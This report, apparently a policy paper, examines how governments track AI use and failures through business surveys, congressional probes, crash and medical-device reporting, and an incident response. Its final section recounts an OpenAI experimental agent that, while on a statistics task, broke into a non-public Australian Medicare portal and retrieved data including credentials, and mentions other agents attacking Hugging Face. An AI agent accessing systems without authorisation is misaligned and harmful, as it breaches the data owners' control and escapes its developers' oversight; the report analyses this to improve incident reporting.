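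The form may cover large layoffs well, because they are hard to hide, and still be inaccurate on this one question. It also misses companies that use AI to shrink gradually, by not replacing people who leave. The state could interview a sample of the companies that filed about what happened to the dismissed employees' work. Their answers would be easier than a blank box to compare with job advertisements and software purchases.

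### The Census Bureau's survey

The US Census Bureau measures AI use through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers every kind of business with employees except farms. The bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and contacts each group once every twelve weeks. It publishes results every two weeks, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025). This is far quicker than any of the inventories and registers.

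The survey asks whether the business has used AI in the last two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked about using AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about using AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot to write job advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Under the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. The new wording raised it to 17% almost at once. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* treats the change as a natural experiment, since firms could hardly have adopted AI that fast. About two fifths of the new figure therefore comes from uses the old question missed.

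The bureau's own staff disagreed about the change. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by the corporate card company Ramp, reports that a Census economist said the change meant starting again and losing the ability to track adoption from 2023 to 2025. Ramp supported the new wording because so much business use of AI is in back-office work. The new question better measures how many firms use AI at all, but the bureau could have kept the old series comparable by asking each version of the question to half of the sample for a few months. Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 is a rough substitute that assumes office uses had always grown at the same pace as uses in production.

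The share of US firms using AI was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported that the share had reached about a quarter by December 2026 and was above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

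The bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and so far the answers have predicted actual use fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to use it, and the Federal Reserve found that actual use at the end of June was in line with that. Few of the other sources that governments rely on give any indication of future use.

The survey's main weakness is that many businesses do not reply. The bureau can partly correct for this by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of firm that reply less often, such as small ones, but it can't correct for an unknown link between using AI and replying. For example, if 20% of firms use AI, and 30% of those firms reply but only 20% of the others do, AI users will make up 27% of the replies. The survey could equally understate AI use, if the firms busiest with new technology have the least time for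 forms. A constant error would distort the trend in AI use less than the estimated level.

### Why workers report more AI use than firms

The polling company Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year. That is about twice the Census figure for firms, but both can be right because Gallup counted employees rather than firms.

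The Census Bureau counts businesses, most of which are small, while Gallup counts people, many of whom work for large businesses. In a hypothetical economy with 90 firms of ten people and ten firms of 500, if 20 of the small firms and six of the large ones used AI, 26% of firms would use it, but those firms would employ 54% of the workers.

Firm size can't explain the whole gap in the real figures, however. In May 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees told the bureau that they used AI, and the share was lower among smaller firms. Even if everybody in the firms that said yes had used it, the total would have been well short of 53%, unless the very largest employers were far more likely to use AI than the average firm in that group.

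The period each survey asks about explains some of the remaining difference. Gallup counts someone who uses AI four times a year as a user, but that person will have used it in at most four of the year's 26 two-week periods. When Gallup asked about daily use, the figure was 16%.

Employees also use AI without their employer's knowledge. Gallup counts someone who pastes an e-mail into a chatbot on a personal phone as an AI user, but the manager who fills in the Census form may not know about it. The gap was similar a year earlier. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, put AI use at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals said in another survey that they used generative AI for work. Part of the difference is useful to a government because it suggests how much AI use a register filled in by managers would miss. Surveying managers and employees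 at the same firms could measure this directly.

The two surveys give good evidence of how common AI is in firms of different industries and sizes, and how fast its use is growing, but much less evidence of what firms use it for. A shop that drafts a newsletter with a chatbot and an insurer that rejects claims with one are both recorded as a yes. Federal law also forbids the Census Bureau to pass an individual firm's answers to a regulator. That probably makes firms more willing to answer honestly, but it means that a labour department could not use the survey to find employers with a faulty hiring tool. The headline question also doesn't cover which model a firm uses or who made it, which Congress became interested in knowing in 2026.

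### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They argue that the models could become as hard to remove as equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. American networks bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment.

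The committees started from a company's voluntary public statement. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, the chief executive of the rental platform Airbnb, told Bloomberg that the company relied on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was "fast and cheap". The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee quoted the remark in a letter to Chesky the following April. They wrote on the same day to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the committees asked about the companies' use of Chinese models, their reasons for choosing them and their communications with the developers. In July the committees also wrote to the delivery company DoorDash, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*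 (2026).

The companies' answers were much more specific than anything in the Census tables. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on computers in the United States. One assistant built on them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models in a "non-trivial" way, by which it meant spending at least $5,000 on running them. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

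Anysphere built Composer 2, its main model, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only because an independent developer worked it out.

Requiring developers to report their customers would have revealed little of this. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who uses it, and an American agency could not easily compel a Chinese company to answer. A company that downloads the model can also adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product. The buyer may then report in good faith that it uses no Chinese AI.

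Download counts, the obvious alternative, don't show how many American companies use Chinese models. According to the House report, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading website for sharing open models. This shows that many developers around the world are interested in them, but one download may end up on thousands of machines or on none, and a program that fetches the same files every night adds to the count each time. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls measuring the adoption of open models inherently hard.

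The three cases in the committees' report don't show how many American companies use Chinese models. The committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive", and they began with a company that had already attracted attention. They also use the report to argue for a policy that includes barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Even someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated, since Airbnb runs its models on American machines, has a practical reason to want to know which companies use Chinese models. If researchers found a serious flaw in a version of Qwen, the government would not know whom to warn.

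Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that the report's 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where a model came from and an AI "bill of materials". Each supplier would list the models in its product, and each buyer would pass the list on with its own additions. If Anysphere had supplied one, its customers would have seen Moonshot's name without an outside developer's help. The scheme would fail wherever a company in the chain left out a model, so somebody would have to test a sample of products against their lists. A cheaper first step would be to add a question about open-weight models to the Census survey. Some managers would not know the answer, but the government would have an estimate of how many companies knowingly use such models.

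### The Bank of England's survey of financial firms

British financial regulators ask for more detail than the Census Bureau does. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority of how banks, insurers and other financial firms use AI. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year.

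The questions about suppliers are the most useful to a regulator because the answers show how far banks depend on the same companies, which a count of banks using AI would not. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported for cloud services and computing power. A serious failure at one of those three could harm many banks at once, even if each had managed its own risks sensibly.

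The sample is much weaker than the American one. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* notes that the survey was voluntary and that only about 100 firms answered every question, out of the tens of thousands that the regulators supervise. If those firms were a random sample, the 80% figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. But firms with a lot of AI to describe may have been keener to take part. The 2% that give agents a high degree of autonomy may be only two firms.

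Comparisons with earlier surveys also need care. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. The 80% in the latest survey covers only agents, so it is not comparable with those figures. Outside companies supplied a third of all AI uses in 2024, but the 53% covers only the most important systems, so dependence on suppliers may have grown by less than the difference between the two figures.

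Unlike the Census Bureau, the two regulators can use their ordinary powers to question particular firms after a worrying result. But they may not learn much from the firms alone. Only 24% of respondents said they had a deep understanding of the systems they bought, and 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances that the systems were safe. To check those assurances, the regulators would have to test the systems themselves or get the evidence from the suppliers.

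## Crash and injury reports for driverless cars and medical devices

Surveys of firms show how many use AI, but not how often it fails. American regulators have for years required reports of failures in cars and medical devices. Companies must report certain crashes in which software was driving. Device makers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and device makers must also report some malfunctions. The regulators publish most of this, so outsiders have been able to check it for gaps.

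### The crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 and served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The agency already collected some reports of deaths and injuries, but only every quarter and only when someone had alleged a defect. Those reports did not identify vehicles with automated driving, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The order now names 106 companies, and other companies have no duty to report until the agency adds them.

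The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in the robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while a human watches the road, as in Tesla's Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules:

| Deadline | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
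|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company has notice | Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | The same, except tow-aways |
| 15th of the following month | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, and cheaper ones if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a crash just because the software handed control back at the last moment. The company has "notice" once it receives information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. An American carmaker has to report a crash even if it is certain that the other driver was to blame. The EU's AI Act is more lenient, since a provider has to report an incident only after establishing that its system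 caused it, or probably did.

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. The agency extended this to five days because its staff often did not follow up for several days, and most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash. The 2025 amendment also introduced the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring companies to report driver-assistance crashes just because a vehicle was towed. A fall in reports after that date could therefore reflect the new rules rather than safer cars.

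### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet. A safety regulator most needed to know about this second movement because Cruise's software caused it, whereas another driver had caused the first collision.

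NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled the case in September 2024, describes what the federal agency received. The day after the crash, Cruise gave it a video that included the dragging. Later that day, Cruise filed its compulsory report, which described events only until the car first stopped and so left out the dragging. The ten-day report left it out too. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report until 3 November.

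California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, wrote in its suspension order of 24 October that Cruise had shown it footage only up to the car's first stop, and that it had learned of the later movement from another government agency. The DMV then asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm later hired by the company concluded that staff had tried to rely on the video to show what happened, that internet trouble had interfered in some meetings, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. On either account, the omission was discovered because regulators shared information.

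Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its California permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer carry passengers without a driver in San Francisco, its main market. Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, Newsday reported. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

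As part of the settlement, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The review is weaker evidence than the video because Cruise did it itself.

### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla on 19 August 2025. Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened, most of which it should have reported within one or five days of learning about them. It had sent many of the reports in a single batch. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to the agency's opening document (NHTSA (2025)).

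The explanation matters legally because the deadline runs from the day the company has notice of a crash, not the day of the crash itself. If the fault kept Tesla from learning of a crash, a report filed six months after the crash may have been on time. The agency therefore asked Tesla for the date it first heard of each crash and a history of the system failures that might have delayed its reports.

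NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in September, listed 123 suspect reports. The agency had also received allegations that Tesla had not passed on some crashes reported by customers, and it asked for a list of every such crash. A revised letter in October dropped the request for a list and instead asked Tesla to explain how it handled complaints and lawsuits. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a particular crash that had killed four people. Tesla may have had a good reason, but officials had learned of the crash from a newspaper article rather than through the reporting system.

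Tesla replied in November. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its answers secret permanently, arguing that they revealed how its vehicles transmit data and how it investigates incidents. The maximum penalty for late reports is $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. If all 123 reports were unlawfully late and formed one series, Tesla would reach that cap once each report was 41 days late.

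Another investigation shows why reporting delays matter. In October 2024 the agency began examining whether Full Self-Driving failed to detect when glare or dust had blinded its cameras, after four crash reports suggested a pattern. Tesla did not report one fatal crash, from November 2023, until the following June. It began work on an update the day after filing the report. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) adds that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led it to under-report such crashes. The investigation, which covers an estimated 2.4 million cars, has since moved to a more detailed engineering analysis.

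### Why the raw counts mislead

The agency expects about 5,400 crash reports a year about automated driving systems and 3,700 about driver assistance, which is installed on millions of cars. These totals don't show which technology is safer. Companies have to report minor damage for automated systems but not for driver assistance, and without those monthly reports the total for automated systems falls to about 2,800. Even then the totals aren't comparable, because neither accounts for how far the cars drove and companies differ in how many of their crashes they hear about.

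Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so the reports alone don't give a crash rate. Makers also receive different amounts of telemetry, the data that a car sends back to its maker. A robotaxi company usually knows about a crash almost immediately. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that some makers may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. If two makers each have 100 reportable crashes, but one learns of 90 and the other of ten, the better-informed maker will look nine times as dangerous. Telemetry can also miss the most severe crashes. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out that a crash severe enough to destroy a car's transmitter leaves the maker with no data.

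Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, who signed the letter, want companies to report miles driven, fleet size and road type. They also object that Tesla regularly withholds details of its crashes as confidential. The order allows this for only three fields, but one of them is the narrative, which is usually the most informative part. The agency says the order is an early-warning system for defects and was never meant to rank companies. That is a fair description of its purpose, and a few detailed reports may be more useful than a crash rate for spotting a defect. But even an early warning is easier to interpret if officials know whether a company's fleet has doubled. The agency reviewed the order in 2026 and kept it unchanged, although it had required Cruise to report its vehicles and miles by postal district every 90 days. The same rule would add little work for other robotaxi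 companies, since they already track every car.

### Waymo's safety record and its freeway suspension

Waymo publishes the missing mileage itself. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts against the reports it files under the order and, in principle, against police and insurance records, but the mileage comes from the company. Only very large errors would change the conclusion. If the true reduction were only half as big, Waymo's cars would have had 59 crashes instead of 18, so the company would have had to miss about 70% of them or overstate its mileage more than threefold. Hiding that many injury crashes would be difficult because other drivers,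 police officers and hospitals would know about them. The choice of "comparable" human drivers is easier to dispute, since it depends on the roads, the cars and how many minor crashes by human drivers go unreported.

A low injury rate does not rule out a dangerous fault that has yet to hurt anyone. On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). It said three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and cited a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. The DMV called the repeated entries an imminent hazard because people and equipment are present in construction zones.

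These facts came from the regulator. The public had also seen a widely shared clip of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, which Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted and announced that it had voluntarily stopped freeway rides elsewhere. This affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to company information reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The public did not learn of the DMV's order until 17 November, when a local newspaper broke the story.

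The federal order covers only crashes, so if Waymo is right that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing, it had no duty to report any of this. The order also doesn't require a report when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without crashing. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies to address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The senators want to require companies to report such incidents, along with traffic violations and sudden stops. Requiring a report for every sudden stop would probably overwhelm the agency with trivial incidents, but entering a closed work zone or delaying an ambulance is rare and serious enough to report.

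### AI in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices with significant risks before companies may sell them, and it publishes a list of the authorised devices that use AI. By mid-2025 the list had more than 1,200 entries, about three quarters of them in radiology. The FDA compiles the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its authorisations, so it can miss devices whose summaries don't mention AI. The FDA does not present the list as complete. The list also omits software that the law does not treat as a medical device, such as some programs that advise doctors and let them review the reasoning. It doesn't show which hospitals use each device.

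Reports of harm go into a separate database, long known as MAUDE. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. That last category covers some near misses, which the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. A hospital's report may therefore expose a manufacturer that conceals a death. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Under the crash-reporting order, only companies must report, although anyone can complain to NHTSA.

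In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) checked 823 AI devices from the FDA's list against this database and found 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Nearly all the reports concerned fewer than five devices, mainly a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor. Most of the other devices had no reports.

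Hundreds of devices probably did not go years without a single reportable fault. Some may have had few users, but others may have had faults that were hard to notice or trace to the software. Users of the two products that dominate the reports can catch a wrong answer quickly, because a laboratory can identify a microbe by a second method and a patient who gets an odd glucose reading can test again. When a program overlooks a tumour on a scan, the error may not emerge until the patient falls ill, and by then nobody may connect it to the software.

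Many reports also lack the information needed to tell whether AI was at fault. *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) covers 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. Of these, 108 (25%) were judged potentially related to the AI, and 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to decide. The rest concerned other problems, so counting all reports about AI devices would greatly overstate the known failures of AI.

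The form sorts events into deaths, injuries and malfunctions, which suits a cracked implant or a pump that stops. Babic and colleagues argue that it suits software errors badly, because an AI device can become less accurate without anything breaking, when its patients differ from those in its training data or when medical practice changes. Suppose a program finds 90% of the cancers in mammograms, and a hospital's new scanner reduces that to 80%. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, missed cancers would rise from six to 12. Every program misses some cancers, so none of the 12 would look like a malfunction that a doctor should report. Somebody would have to compare the program's results with later diagnoses across thousands of patients to notice the change.

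### What makes the reports checkable

A crash happens at a known place and time, and people other than the company usually see it. Reports under the order identify the vehicle by serial number, and the FDA's database names the device. An investigator can therefore match a company's report to a police report or a hospital file. By contrast, the incidents that California requires developers of frontier models to report can take place entirely on a company's own computers.

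Officials could also use independent records to estimate how complete these lists are, a figure that most of the other lists lack. For example, they could draw a random sample of police reports on injury crashes involving robotaxis and check whether each crash appears in the federal data. This would work less well for driver assistance, because a police officer at the scene often can't tell whether the software was on. The best evidence then is the car's own data, which the agency may have to get from the manufacturer.

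A regulator's power to demand further data matters as much as the original crash or injury report. NHTSA could ask Tesla for an account of its system failures and fine the company for each day it didn't comply, while California could take Cruise's cars off the road. In both cases, regulators already had some evidence to compare with the company's account. To check an AI program that reads scans, the FDA would need similar evidence from hospitals, such as a regular sample of the program's results alongside the patients' eventual diagnoses.

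## The Medicare portal breach: what Australia's government knew and when

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally got into an Australian government health statistics portal without permission. Officials learned of it 84 days later, from an e-mail OpenAI had sent the day before. The government had nothing comparable to the witness and damaged car that regulators can usually check a company's report against when a driverless car hits someone.

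The dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Information Age used them to reconstruct who knew what on each day.

### The breach and its date

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. As a training exercise in finding and interpreting published statistics, OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics body, and failed. It then found a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved data.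 Services Australia, the agency that administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare, ran this portal.

News reports disagree about when the breach happened. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 July. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that he said 18 June. According to the tabled papers, the breach happened at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. It was still 18 June in the United States, so the 18 June date probably reflects US time. The July date is probably a mistake, since OpenAI also says the breach happened in June.

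| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
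| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The delay had three causes. The government did not detect the intrusion, OpenAI was slow to find and report it, and officials were then slow to pass the news to one another. The first two causes covered the same 83 days, so the delay would have been shorter if either the government or OpenAI had acted promptly.

### Nobody in Australia noticed

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's e-mail. He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated". Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the portal's protection to a fence that was not particularly high. If they are right, better monitoring by Services Australia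 would have had a reasonable chance of catching the agent.

The agent might still have gone unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that it had deleted anything or kept a way back in, so users would have had no fault to report. The portal was also popular with researchers and academics, so an agent looking up drug spending may not have stood out among them.

Monitoring could have saved more time than any other remedy, because an alert on 19 June would have come 83 days before the e-mail. But the alert might have shown only that somebody had broken in. Officials would still have needed OpenAI to tell them that the intruder was an AI agent, what its task was and that nobody had told it to break in. Gallagher said that even after the e-mail, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September.

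### OpenAI's 83 days

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. It found the breach while searching its records of billions of earlier training and testing runs. The company began that search after other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and might not have found the breach otherwise.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He said the company had since learned that it was better to send partial information early. The EU's AI Act already allows an incomplete first report.

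A notification duty would have shortened the 29 days. If Australian law had given OpenAI three days from 12 August, the company would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The EU's normal limit of 15 days would have made the deadline 27 August, 14 days before the e-mail. Neither deadline would have affected the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

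The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. The EU's definition requires actual harm. The agent took statistics that Marles described as "not particularly sensitive" and that the government has since published, so an Australian law with the EU's definition would probably not have required OpenAI to report the breach.

To shorten the first 54 days, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents during training and testing, or to search the records within a set time. Searching the records afterwards is expensive. OpenAI said in the autumn that its wider review was costing more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to go through 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI can afford that, but a small developer could not. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI has expanded its monitoring and restricted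 its models' access to networks since the breach.

### Two weeks inside the government

OpenAI sent its e-mail at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, to an address the public can use to report security problems. Services Australia's cyber security team checks that inbox daily but did not notice the message until 2.12 p.m. on Friday, almost 36 hours later. The team began testing the reported flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday.

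This would have been a tolerable response to an ordinary tip about a website flaw. OpenAI had called the matter a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff set about checking and fixing it. But the e-mail also said that an OpenAI model had already used the flaw, so it concerned people well beyond the agency. The Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the e-mail nine days after OpenAI sent it.

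A named contact point could have removed most of those nine days. If OpenAI had written directly to the coordinator, for instance, the coordinator could have alerted Services Australia and the Prime Minister's office on the same day. With a three-day notification duty as well, the Prime Minister's office would have known by about 15 August instead of 19 September, which is 35 days sooner but still 57 days after the breach.

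The person at the contact point would also have to recognise what the message meant. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), later found that the government had designed and tested its procedures for malicious attacks, not for novel incidents of this kind. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. It would help if agencies passed on any report of an AI agent acting without authorisation as soon as they read it, and tested the flaw afterwards.

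The government then took another five days to tell the public. According to the tabled messages, staff worried during the response that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, after speaking by phone to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it had notified the government was unacceptable.

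### OpenAI's account

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. Its review had found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. The government also said the agent had accessed no personal information. These statements are more credible than most self-reported assurances because the portal hosted aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies.

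OpenAI's two accounts also differ about credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In its e-mail of 10 September, the company said it had no evidence that the agent had accessed any. In the statement 18 days later, as Gibson quotes it, OpenAI listed credentials among what the agent had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between, or it may have meant different kinds of credentials. Either way, an official who relied on the e-mail would have underestimated what the agent took, even though OpenAI had spent four weeks establishing the facts before sending it. Officials can check such statements against the portal's records, if the agency kept them.

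The statement also described activity at three other public bodies, which shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a breach. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model obtained technical information and logs through a public mapping tool. At the Victorian health department, agents retrieved survey statistics, and OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this the department had meant to make accessible. A law covering only successful break-ins would not apply to the first case and might not apply to the other two.

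By early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. It had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon said the company knew of no further Australian cases. Anthropic, a rival developer, told the same hearing that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems by its models and found none. The government has no independent count to check either answer against, and a developer that has not searched its records may have no incidents to report.

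### The government's response

The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government also ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems. These measures should make the next intrusion harder, but finding earlier ones would also require searching old access records.

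Two taskforces followed, one in the government and one at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company promised money for a local response taskforce and better cyber defences. PM&C recommended that the government work with OpenAI's taskforce and explore exchanging staff with AI developers. Exchanges could give officials contacts who understand the systems, but officials would still depend on the companies for information.

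On the day he announced the breach, Albanese said an inquiry would examine how Australia's security agencies had missed it. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review, also released that day, cover reporting requirements, information sharing within government, the duties of AI companies, whether the law is adequate and ways to strengthen government networks. They do not cover why nobody noticed the agent. The review's executive summary does not explain this either, though it recommends using more AI in cyber defence, reducing old technology and connecting fewer systems to the internet.

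The review is clearer about OpenAI. It found the company's first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method, but said the company had been constructive since then. PM&C expects more incidents. It concludes that Australia must rely on close cooperation with AI developers, backed by requirements to share information promptly, because developers know better than anyone else what their models can do and how they behave.

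On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. One is to "consider" making it compulsory to report AI safety incidents within a set time. These incidents would include misaligned behaviour, in which a system acts in ways its developers did not intend. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. Albanese has promised a new AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce an AI bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome compulsory reporting. California, where both companies are based, already has an incident-reporting law, SB 53.

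Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists six obligations the government is considering for AI companies. Besides rapid notification, they include independent evaluation of models and security controls at every stage of development and deployment. Covering every stage is important because a law limited to products on the market would not have applied to the experimental model that entered the portal.

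The review also proposes protecting companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. This would be based on Australia's existing "Limited Use" protection, which restricts how officials may use information that companies share about cyber incidents. The review also recommends that officials consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare portal. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that executives should be criminally liable, because AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them.

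The two proposals could conflict. A company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible if its own report could start a prosecution, and in this case the government had no other source. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by barring prosecutors from using a prompt and honest report as evidence, while making it an offence to conceal an incident or report it late. A company would still have little reason to search its old records unless the law also required it to.

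## California's incident-reporting law and the attack on Hugging Face

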